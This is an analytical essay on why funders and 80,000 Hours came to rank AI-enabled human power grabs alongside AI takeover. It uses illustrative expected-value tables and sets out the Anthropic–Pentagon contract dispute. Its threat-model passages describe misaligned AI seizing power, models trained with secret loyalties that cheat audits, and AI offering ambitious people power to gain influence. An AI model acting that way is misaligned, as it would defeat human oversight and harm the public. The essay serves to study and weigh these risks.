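### Money from AI company shares

Much of the expected growth in giving depends on how much AI companies are worth. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Berger told Smith in September to expect about $40 billion, which he said was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

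Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the forecast depended on both listings. Stan also argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' market value. If investors lost confidence in Anthropic, there could then be less money to check its models.

When a donor plans to give away shares, the value of the gift depends on the share price. As a hypothetical example, a million shares set aside for charity would be worth $100 million at $100 each but $60 million at $60 each.

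Grantmakers were already preparing for this money. Coefficient said it was spending faster mainly because it expected the new donations and because transformative AI might arrive sooner than it had thought. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wanted them to grow before the new donors arrived. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026.

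EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds linked to the effective altruism movement, went further and opened a new fund. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it argued that later donors would need projects to expand, and that someone had to pay for those projects while they were small and likely to fail.

### The same risk, a lower bar

More money can make a project worth funding even if nobody changes their mind about the risk. Suppose a funder puts the chance of a coup at 10%, and a $1 million project would remove one thousandth of that risk:

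0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001

The project lowers the chance of a coup by 1 in 10,000. The funder rejects the proposal if it requires a reduction of at least 2 in 10,000 for each million dollars. It would accept if its estimate of the chance of a coup doubled from 10% to 20%, or if it had enough money to halve its requirement. An outsider who saw only the new grant could not tell which change led to it.

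Coefficient made a change of this kind in global health. According to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, Coefficient lowered its funding bar from 2,000 to 1,000 times its baseline for the good done per dollar. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 times a different baseline. A project scoring 1,500 on Coefficient's scale could now receive money, even though the disease it treated had not become worse.

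A larger budget also makes it easier to give a subject its own programme. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview directed $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and would direct about $350 million in 2026, the year of its power concentration call. A $20 million programme would have taken a third of the 2025 total but less than 6% of the 2026 total. Longview could easily have judged the subject worth a call only once it could afford one without giving up much else.

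The timing fits this explanation well, but money alone is not enough. Coefficient closed its governance call because it had other uses for the staff who read the applications, even though its AI giving was also growing fast at the time.

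## How much a probability counts in a priority ranking

Probability is only one input to a ranking of problems, so the ranking can change even if nobody revises their estimate of the risk. In the same way, more money can lift a project over a funder's bar. According to 80,000 Hours, how pressing a problem is depends on its scale, neglectedness and solvability multiplied together. If each could vary by a factor of 100, one problem could be a million times as pressing as another.

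80,000 Hours doesn't expect gaps that large, partly because the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve. But because the factors are multiplied, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the harm or halving the number of people already working on the problem.

### The formula

A rough version for catastrophic risks looks like this:

value of one more worker ≈ probability × severity × solvability ÷ people already working

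*Severity* is the share of the future's value that the catastrophe would destroy, so a severity of 1 means losing all of it. Probability and severity together make up what 80,000 Hours calls scale. Solvability here means how much of the risk goes away each time the workforce doubles.

Dividing by the number of people already working on a problem accounts for diminishing returns. If every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk, going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the hundredth person adds about ten times as much as the thousandth. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns, and 80,000 Hours assumes it when comparing AI risk with global health.

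Here is the formula for AI takeover and a human power grab, with equal solvability:

| | AI takeover | Human power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 10% |
| Severity | 1 | 0.3 |
| People already working | 1,000 | 40 |
| Value of one more worker | 0.25 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00025 | 0.10 × 0.3 ÷ 40 = 0.00075 |

An extra worker is worth three times as much on human power grabs as on AI takeover, entirely because so few people work on power grabs. Before dividing by the number of people working on each problem, AI takeover is the larger problem by a factor of about eight (0.25 against 0.03).

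If the estimated probability of a power grab doubled to 20%, the advantage would double from 3 to 6. If the field grew to 400 people instead, the advantage would fall to 0.3, and an extra worker would do more good on AI takeover. The probability would have to rise from 10% to 100% to cancel out that growth.

The next table shows the value of an extra worker on power grabs divided by the value of an extra worker on AI takeover. When this ratio is above 1, power grabs rank higher.

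| Probability of a power grab | 40 workers | 120 workers | 400 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |

Given the other inputs, power grabs come first with 40 workers if their probability is above 3.3%. Davidson's reasoning about American coups is consistent with anything from about 10% to 30%, so power grabs come first across that whole range. With 400 workers, the threshold is 33%, and AI takeover comes first across the range. The exact probability matters most when the field has between 120 and 360 people, because the threshold then falls within the range.

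A low enough estimate determines a problem's ranking. In 2024, 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism at 0.3%. Even with a severity of 1 and only 40 workers, the ratio is 0.3.

### Which inputs have a source

The workforce numbers have the best support, though that support is uneven. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis by Stephen McAleese for its figure of about 1,000 people. McAleese counted roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time AI safety researchers. The non-technical group could include some people who work on power concentration.

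The figure of 40 people was chosen from within the "few dozen" in 80,000 Hours' profile. The career guide's "tens" has no visible source, because its footnote cites a history of the world economy, presumably by mistake. The ratio would be 4.8 with 25 people and 2.4 with 50.

The two counts also measure different things, because not all of the few dozen people work on power concentration full-time. If the 40 spent half their time on it on average, they would amount to 20 full-time workers, and the ratio would rise from 3 to 6, the same increase as from doubling the probability.

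The 10% is Davidson's guess for a coup in the United States. The 25% for AI takeover is illustrative, though it is close to Christiano's 22%. Davidson thinks the two risks are about equally likely. If both are 10%, the ratio is 7.5, so someone can come to favour work on power grabs just by becoming less worried about AI takeover.

Both severities are also illustrative, as is equal solvability, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that doubling the alignment workforce from 1,000 to 2,000 would cut the risk of AI takeover by a tenth, from 25% to 22.5%. Equal solvability then means that only 40 extra people could cut the risk of a power grab by a tenth, from 10% to 9%. If they achieved a third of that reduction, the two problems would rank equally.

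The formula is also least reliable for very small fields. The ratio would be 30 if four people worked on power grabs and infinite if nobody did. An infinite ratio is absurd because the first person to work on a problem may make no progress alone.

It is also hard to decide who counts as working on power grabs. If a tenth of what alignment researchers do also protects against them, for example because they build audits that can find secret loyalties, that is equivalent to another 100 people. The effective workforce is then 140 instead of 40, and the ratio drops to about 0.9, which is enough to reverse the order.

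A ratio of 3 would put power concentration first, but 80,000 Hours ranks it second and calls the top three problems nearly tied. The organisation is wary of very large differences between problems, partly because a problem that scores unusually well on uncertain inputs has probably benefited from some errors (regression to the mean). Someone who discounts a ratio of 3 for that reason, and suspects that power grabs are the harder problem to solve, could easily conclude that the problems are nearly tied.

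### How bad would a human takeover be?

If the other inputs stay the same, the ratio is ten times the severity of a human takeover. At a severity of 0.1 the two problems tie, and at 0.9 a worker on power grabs is worth nine times as much as one on the other problem. The dispute over severity can therefore change the ranking as much as the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of a coup. 80,000 Hours takes no firm side, writing in a note to its profile that it isn't immediately obvious that human or AI control is much worse than the other.

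In his essay for Forethought, Davidson leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. He starts with how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and life still often does. AI developers choose what to reward, and they can watch a system's actions and some of its thinking much more closely than any society can watch its members.

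This supports a claim about average humans and average AI systems, but only a few humans or AI systems would seize power. Davidson therefore asks what we could learn from a takeover about whoever carried it out.

If an AI system seized power, its developers must have failed to make it accept human control. Davidson thinks this is strong evidence that the system is disobedient but only moderate evidence that its other values are bad. A system could care about human happiness and still take over because it had never learned that it shouldn't. He accepts that people know far less about the values of future AI than about human values. The range of possible AI values is wider, so the systems that seized power could be worse than the humans who did, even if the average system were better than the average person.

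A human who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed and callous. People also do harm out of sadism or revenge, and Davidson sees little reason for an AI system to have those motives unless its training accidentally rewarded them. He adds that a human ruler might make enormous mistakes, such as in dealing with threats, although one who took good AI advice could avoid most of them.

The argument's main weakness, as Davidson concedes, is that it extrapolates from chatbots. Systems that learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, could learn to dislike doing anything the task doesn't strictly require. A civilisation run on that principle might contain very little that humans value. He suggests training such systems in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes get feedback on how they treated them.

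### The case that it would lose much less

Several LessWrong readers of the Forethought essay were unconvinced. One wrote that the arguments made human takeover look better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty. Another objected to Davidson's claim that AI systems will probably care about things humans can recognise. Networks that learn by trial and error have often picked up goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and the commenter saw no reason to expect those goals to make sense to people.

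The same commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human power grab to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead, while many goals an AI system might acquire by accident would lead to extinction as a side effect.

One critic replied that this proves little, because everyone in history, even Hitler, has needed other people to cooperate with them. The critic argued that a ruler who could replace anyone with an AI system he liked better might kill more than 95% of humanity. The response was that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people. They want to be loved, admired or feared, and a ruler would probably not find an imitation good enough. The critic expected AI companions to be better company than humans on almost any measure.

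Survivors of a human takeover might eventually recover their freedom, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to put the severity of a takeover below 1. How far below depends on how likely recovery is, and the chance may be small if AI can protect a regime from rebellion and keep following the dictator's wishes after his death, as 80,000 Hours fears.

The answer also depends on a person's values. 80,000 Hours notes that on some philosophical views, political power matters only because it protects people from tyranny. Someone who holds such a view would see almost no loss in a permanently benevolent dictatorship. Someone who worries mainly about suffering might put the severity of a cruel dictatorship above 1, since a future full of torture could be worse than one with no people.

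A single severity figure is an average over all these possibilities. To take invented numbers, suppose that there is a 50% chance of a mild ruler who loses a tenth of the future's value, a 40% chance of a mediocre one who loses four tenths, and a 10% chance of a sadist whose rule is as bad as losing the whole future twice over:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.41

Almost half of the total comes from the worst case, a sadistic dictator. Two people who agree about the typical dictator could still disagree widely about severity if one gives that case more weight.

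The severity of AI takeover may also be below 1. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that alignment work mostly affects worlds where alignment narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails. Where it narrowly fails, the AI systems would be more likely to keep some human values. If AI takeover destroyed only half of the future's value, the original ratio of 3 would become 6.

### When a human takeover prevents an AI takeover

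So far the calculation has treated human takeover and AI takeover as independent. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson considers a case in which a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. The commenter who challenged this case assumed instead that a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover.

In its simplest form, the objection assumes that a human takeover removes all risk of AI takeover. Preventing the human takeover then brings that risk back:

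value of preventing a human takeover = its severity − the AI takeover risk that returns

AI takeover has a severity of 1, so the returning risk needs no further multiplication. If a human takeover has a severity of 0.1 and the returning risk is 25%, the value of preventing the coup is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, which means that preventing it would make the future worse on average. If the severity is 0.9, the value is 0.90 − 0.25 = +0.65, and preventing the coup is clearly worthwhile.

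| Severity of a human takeover | 5% risk returns | 10% risk returns | 25% risk returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.65 |

Davidson's own estimate of AI takeover risk, about 10%, makes his one-in-ten case exactly neutral.

In the earlier comparison, human takeover had a severity of 0.3. If a 25% risk returns once a takeover is prevented, the benefit of preventing it falls from 0.3 to 0.05, and the ratio falls from 3 to 0.5. This reverses the ranking even though the probability of a coup hasn't changed, and doubling that probability would only restore a tie.

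If preventing a coup has negative value, a higher probability of a coup weakens the case for prevention. Someone who put the severity at 0.1 and the returning risk at 25% should support prevention less as coups seem more likely, because it would do more harm. So anyone who claims that rising estimates strengthened the case for this work is assuming that a human takeover is bad enough, or the returning risk small enough, for prevention to help.

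### Would the risk of AI takeover really come back?

Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, called the objection a good point. He agreed that AI takeover would probably be much less likely after a successful coup, partly because the race inside that country would be over. But he doubted that preventing the coup would restore much of that risk.

He reasoned that AI systems that hand a country over to the coup leader are probably aligned, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. This shifts the answer toward the left columns of the table, where the returning risk is lower. If that risk is only 5%, preventing a coup is worth +0.05 even at a severity of 0.1.

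The commenter had anticipated this objection in a footnote, writing that it holds only if a human takeover displaces AI takeovers and peaceful futures equally. Finnveden thinks a human takeover mostly displaces peaceful futures.

Another participant doubted that obedience during a coup is such strong evidence of alignment, since misaligned systems might keep a useful human leader in place for a time. This would weaken Finnveden's evidence, but also the objection that stopping a coup brings back the risk of an AI takeover. If the systems eventually push the leader aside, the coup would not have prevented a takeover.

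The same participant gave two more reasons to expect the risk to remain high after a coup. The first was that countries might still be racing one another. The second was that a successful coup in the United States would mean that people had neglected precautions almost everyone wanted, including security and audits that also protect against misaligned AI. They would probably have neglected basic alignment work as well.

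Suppose, then, that the coup lowers the risk of AI takeover only from 25% to 20%. At a severity of 0.1, the expected loss with the coup is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.28

Without the coup it is 0.25, so preventing the coup is worth 0.03. Even someone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad would then have a small reason to prevent it.

The objection works best in a future where the AI systems that carry out the coup are obedient, but competition would have pushed people into building more powerful systems that were not. The new dictator, having no rivals, slows down and avoids this. Finnveden considered something similar in his reply about the international race. He argued that AI would already have to be very capable before a coup was possible, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end that race too. He conceded that his argument wouldn't work if the race were very tight.

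This future is possible, but a dictator who had just taken an enormous gamble with AI would have to become careful with it. The country would also need a large international lead, and with one it might have been able to slow down without a dictator. The objection therefore seems too weak to justify welcoming a coup, but it does show that the benefit of preventing one isn't simply its probability multiplied by its severity.

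### Measures that reduce both risks

In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson accepted that his footnote had assumed no effect on AI takeover, and he agreed that people should be very cautious about any measure that reduced one risk by increasing the other. But he didn't think such measures were typical.

Davidson argued that the possibility of a human takeover makes the race worse. Competitors have more reason to take risks because the winner could gain personal control of everything and the losers could end up completely dominated. Misaligned AI could also divide and rule by offering ambitious people more power while gaining influence for itself, a strategy Davidson compared to that of the conquistadors. Proper limits on how people gain power would make this strategy harder.

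Would-be dictators might also help misaligned AI by training systems to hide loyalties and cheat on audits, deploying them without safeguards, or following an AI adviser's plan that they don't fully understand. Stopping the power grab early would prevent all of this.

Besides audits and protection against tampering, Davidson named other measures that would reduce both risks. Safeguards that stop an employee from planting a secret loyalty also make it harder for a misaligned system to pass its goals on to its successors. Clear rules for AI in government and the military make it harder for either humans or AI to misuse it. He was less sure about transparency, since someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might think openness would hinder it, though he wouldn't trust any company that far himself.

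80,000 Hours gives the same general reply to people who hope that concentrated power would make AI safer. It adds that sharing advanced AI more widely could reduce differences in power and help society defend itself, if safeguards are good enough to prevent misuse.

Consider an audit programme that removes one hundredth of each risk, under the assumptions least favourable to preventing coups, a severity of 0.1 and a returning risk of 25%:

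- Effect through power grabs: 0.10 × 0.01 × (−0.15) = −0.00015
- Effect through AI takeover: 0.25 × 0.01 × 1 = +0.0025

The benefit is about 17 times the harm, so the programme would still be worthwhile if it removed only 0.1% of the risk of AI takeover instead of 1%.

This makes audits easy to defend, but it also means that the probability of a power grab barely affects the case for them. Even if the severity is 0.3 and none of the averted risk returns, preventing power grabs adds only 0.0003 to the 0.0025 from AI takeover. A funder who doubled the probability of a coup from 10% to 20% would value the programme about 11% more. A funder who had never heard of AI-enabled coups would probably still want to pay for it.

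The estimate matters much more for measures that affect only power grabs, such as limits on what a company may promise a government in a contract, because their whole value is proportional to the estimate. It also matters when a measure reduces one risk and increases the other. Davidson guesses that merging AI development into a single project would make AI takeover less likely and human takeover more likely, although he thinks people worried about AI takeover should also be wary of merging.

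Suppose a project lowered the risk of AI takeover from 25% to 22% and raised the risk of a human power grab from 10% to 15%. Leaving displacement aside, the gain is 0.03, and the loss is 0.05 times the severity of a human takeover relative to an AI takeover. At a severity of 0.3, the loss is 0.015 and the project looks worthwhile. At 0.9, the loss is 0.045 and the project does more harm than good.

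## Political events, shorter AI timelines and a small network of people

Published probabilities explain little of the shift in funding and career advice. More money and a shortage of people working on the problem explain some of it. Three other possible explanations are political events in the United States, a belief that very advanced AI would arrive soon, and the influence of a few people who mostly know one another. If any of these mattered, the dates of the decisions and the reasons people gave for them should show it.

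| Decision | Date | US political events | Arrival of advanced AI | Link to Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's grant call | Summer 2024 | Earlier than the events discussed here | Existing AI already a concern | None known |
| 80,000 Hours' short profile | April 2025 | None named | Rapid progress, no date | Draws largely on the coup report |
| 80,000 Hours' list update | June 2025 | None named | AGI possibly by 2030 | Adds the April profile to the list |
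| 80,000 Hours' full profile | Late 2025 | None named | Superintelligence possibly within a decade | A Forethought researcher wrote it |
| Longview Philanthropy's grant call | Closed July 2026 | Covers both subjects of the Pentagon dispute | Major changes possible within five years | Similar mechanisms to the coup report |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

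In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

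TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute* reports that Amodei said the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and label it a "supply chain risk". Hegseth soon did both. President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered every company doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). The formal notice followed on 4 March. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, called the move unprecedented against an American company.

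Anthropic argued that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, not a private company, and saw its two exceptions as limits on broad kinds of use.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, and permanently blocked the measures (Gellis and Masnick, 2026, *supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting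 of Anthropic*). The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for how the risks of AI-driven power concentration will appear. The dispute is more relevant to an earlier step, the bargaining over who sets limits on military AI, than to a coup itself. Nobody was attempting a coup, and a coup would not be a lawful use of Claude.

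In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described a power grab that depends on this step. In her scenario, a head of state has military AI trained to obey him personally. No company needs a large lead over the others, and several may be selling to the government. The power grab succeeds because the government's own checks have weakened and the companies fail to agree on a joint refusal. In the real dispute, one company refused, but the department said it would only contract with companies that accepted "any lawful use". A refusal by one supplier gives little protection if its competitors take the work.

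Someone who worries mainly about AI companies could draw the opposite lesson, that a private supplier was telling an elected government which lawful operations it could carry out. Hadshar gave an example of why it is hard to restrain both companies and governments. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its systems if a government misused them to seize power. Audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for the company to stage a coup, but they would also remove this check on the government.

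In its full profile, 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would deploy a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030.

### Did politics change the priorities?

Most of the main decisions came before February 2026, too early for the dispute to have caused them. 80,000 Hours already ranked extreme power concentration second on 22 January, a month before Hegseth's ultimatum, and kept it there afterwards. The dispute could have made its staff more confident in that ranking.

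Longview's call is the only large decision that could have been a response to Hegseth and Amodei's failure to reach a deal. Its twelve priority areas include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the subjects of Anthropic's two exceptions, as well as limits on what AI companies provide to governments. This overlap is some evidence of a link, but the coup report had covered military AI a year earlier and the Future of Life Institute had already funded a study of AI-enabled surveillance, so Longview could easily have chosen the same areas even if there had been a deal.

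Concern about presidential power began earlier and fits the dates better. Trump returned to office in January 2025, three months before the coup report and the first 80,000 Hours profile. Davidson discussed the president's attempts to extend his power when explaining his 10% estimate that year. But he put the chance of a coup at only about 2% ignoring AI, so AI accounts for most of his estimate. Politics could still affect that part, since a president who faces few limits can do more with obedient AI.

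Neither the April profile nor the June list update names a current political event. The full profile includes a story about invented companies and an unnamed president, and 80,000 Hours adds that it had no particular real-world actors in mind. Hadshar's interview, published in March 2026, includes a long exchange about how armed forces buy AI, but neither speaker mentions Anthropic. They may have recorded it before the dispute became public.

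This silence is weaker evidence because the writers had reason to avoid politics. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she had first drafted a profile on AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject partly because she had come to care more about other routes to power, and to a significant extent because "coups" was more likely to start a political argument. People might then oppose a safeguard simply because they associated it with the left or the right. She advised other writers that "Boring is good." Longview had a similar reason to exclude partisan projects.

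Writers who followed this advice would have produced much the same text whether or not the president alarmed them, so the wording can't show how much American politics mattered in 2025. Politics can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Future of Life Institute opened its call while Joe Biden was still president.

### AGI by 2030

Shorter timelines should have increased concern about many problems at once. Someone who comes to expect AGI in five years instead of twenty has more reason to worry about every danger it could bring, including dictators, bioweapons and misaligned AI.

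This is roughly what happened at 80,000 Hours. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the transition to AGI go well, in the forum post *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025). Its website dates the decision to April. Its staff now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought there was still time to influence AGI before laws and norms were fixed.

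In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours said it would make very little new material on subjects with no bearing on AGI, and would judge possible work by how much it helped AI go better. It planned to develop deeper views about the biggest risks of advanced AI, but did not mention power grabs.

80,000 Hours put power grabs near the top of its list that June, within three months of the new strategy, which it gave as the reason for widening its coverage. At the same time, it gave more prominence to the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment and *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

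80,000 Hours ranked power grabs almost at the top of its list, while the other new AI problems joined a list of emerging challenges. Earlier AGI would make all of them more urgent, so it can't explain why power grabs rose so much further. The reasons 80,000 Hours gave were how few people worked on power grabs and how severe they might be. Its change of strategy probably explains why it was looking for new AI problems that spring, when the coup report described one in detail.

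In her interview, Hadshar gave another reason to care about timing. People who face a problem in ten years may have vast amounts of AI labour to help them solve it, whereas only people working now can prepare for one that arrives soon. This argument does not clearly favour work on coups, because she expects many power grabs to come at the end of a long, messy process, perhaps inside institutions that don't exist yet. Today's plans for protecting the US government could be irrelevant by then. Partly for this reason, she would prioritise helping people understand events and coordinate, which could also protect against other routes to power.

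### How fast AI improves after that

How fast AI improves after AGI arrives is a separate question from when it arrives, and speed matters more for some power grabs than for others. Hadshar thinks that a company could secretly build a robot army only if AI improved extremely quickly. A president who made military AI personally loyal would not need such rapid progress. Economic routes to power might take a long time, and interference with people's understanding of events could matter more if progress were slower. Someone who expects AGI soon but gradual improvement afterwards should therefore worry relatively more about heads of state and less about a single company.

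In a June 2026 essay about the fast case, Ajeya Cotra argues that a company a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as humans at AI research could quickly become vastly more powerful than its rivals. This is because the same lead would then cover much more progress. For example, if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old rate.

The police and the armed forces might then have to rely on the leading company's AI, even for protection against that AI. Cotra argues that if the system were loyal to the chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. A company that refused to sell its best system might instead use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

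Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but Cotra sees two difficulties. A close race leaves less time to make AI safe, and nobody can control the gap between companies precisely. She is more interested in two legal requirements, with an outside body to check that companies comply:

- A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
- It must train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this.

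The sales rule would make it harder for executives to keep the strongest AI to themselves. It could also give more people dangerous abilities, so it would need good safeguards against misuse.

A reader named Linch thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, and that the executive branch would then decide what the models were trained to value. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens that objection, because it showed that the government could severely punish a leading company while rival suppliers existed. The dispute is weaker evidence about a company whose AI the armed forces couldn't replace, which is the situation that worries Cotra.

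Cotra's essay appeared too late to influence the 80,000 Hours ranking and less than a month before Longview's deadline. It is more useful as evidence that an established researcher took the risk seriously by mid-2026. But she is not a complete outsider, because she, Davidson and Finnveden had all worked at Coefficient Giving.

### The same people in several places

Forethought appears to have influenced 80,000 Hours, which published its first profile in the same month as Forethought's coup report and acknowledged drawing largely on the report. One of the report's three authors then wrote the full profile.

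That profile refers readers to the coup report and to Forethought's form for newcomers, although 80,000 Hours says Forethought's staff pass applicants on to other researchers. 80,000 Hours also names Forethought and Coefficient Giving among the advisers it relies on for its ranking.

These people and organizations are also connected in other ways. MacAskill cofounded both 80,000 Hours and Forethought, and Coefficient Giving employed two of the coup report's authors while they did most of the research. Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar for comments on their definition of extreme power concentration. Forethought made a podcast episode partly because of an article one of its researchers wrote for 80,000 Hours.

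An outsider who sees a research group, a career adviser and a funder agree could easily mistake one judgement for three independent ones. None of these organisations hid the connections, though, and asking a specialist to write an article is not improper.

To see how much this matters, suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that power concentration is a top problem, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose too that an organisation would rate it very highly 60% of the time if it really were a top problem, and 20% of the time if it weren't. These figures are invented. One high rating is then three times as likely if the problem deserves it, so it triples the odds. Three independent high ratings multiply them by 27:

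3 × 3 × 3 = 27

If the second and third organisations copy the first, their ratings add nothing and the odds only triple. An organisation that copies half the time would agree with the first 80% of the time if the problem were a top one and 60% if it weren't, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

| How the other two organisations decide | Odds after all three agree | Probability that it is a top problem |
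|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Copy the first half the time | 5.3 to 4 | 57% |
| Always copy the first | 3 to 4 | 43% |

80,000 Hours' view was probably partly independent of Forethought's. It published several objections to the profile's conclusion and continued to rank AI takeover first, but its staff were assessing a case that Forethought's researchers had largely written.

### Few specialists to ask

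80,000 Hours probably had hardly anyone else to consult. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post from EuroSafeAI, attributes most of the work on the problem to Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI itself. Hadshar called her profile "one of the only write-ups" of the overall risk. In a field this small, the same names would recur even if the danger were real.

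The reply is fair, and it means that the overlap is not evidence against the risk, but it doesn't make the agreement more independent. There is also a selection effect, because people seldom devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. Even specialists who had never met would probably rate the risk higher than equally well-informed people who chose other work.

The specialists disagree with one another. Hadshar thanked nine people for help with the profile, including Davidson and two researchers associated with the work on gradual disempowerment, Nora Ammann and David Duvenaud. She gives more weight than Davidson does to economic forces and people's understanding of events, relative to power grabs. She told 80,000 Hours that researchers on gradual disempowerment had called her distinction between human and AI control arbitrary, and that she partly agreed. These disagreements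 are mostly about which route matters and how to describe it, so they show that people were thinking for themselves, but not that sceptics had tested whether the problem should be a priority.

Outsiders could test parts of the argument. Hadshar's interviewer objected that armed forces buy new technology too slowly for AI to take over before anyone checks it. Hadshar replied that slowness worried her more, because the military might develop no habit of careful vetting and then rush during a crisis. She noted that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. A military procurement specialist with no ties to Forethought could judge this exchange better than either of them, even without a view on superintelligence.

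Hadshar doubts that existing work on antitrust or inequality would naturally produce safeguards designed for AI. She may be right about safeguards, but people in those fields and historians of coups could point out where the scenarios seem unrealistic.

The wider concern about concentrated power has some support independent of Forethought. The Future of Life Institute opened its grant call, which emphasised monopolies and surveillance, before the coup report existed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reached a related worry through the economics of human labour. Neither case shows that people outside Forethought's circle independently considered an AI-enabled coup likely.

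### What people say changed their minds

In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, a Coefficient Giving employee, giving a personal view, rated the risk of human power grabs as equal to or greater than that of AI takeover. They were no longer sure that the field had been right to focus more on misalignment, and hoped to see ten times as many people doing useful work on power concentration by 2027. They did not give a probability or mention any political event.

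80,000 Hours said it updated its list in 2025 because more issues had "come into view" as AI advanced. This fits the timelines explanation but doesn't identify what brought power concentration into view. Hadshar relies heavily on how neglected the issue is. She argued in her interview that it could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction and still be a competitive choice for someone deciding what to work on.

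Formation Research gives the most specific account, crediting the coup report and Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours for Lamerton's switch to working on secret loyalties.
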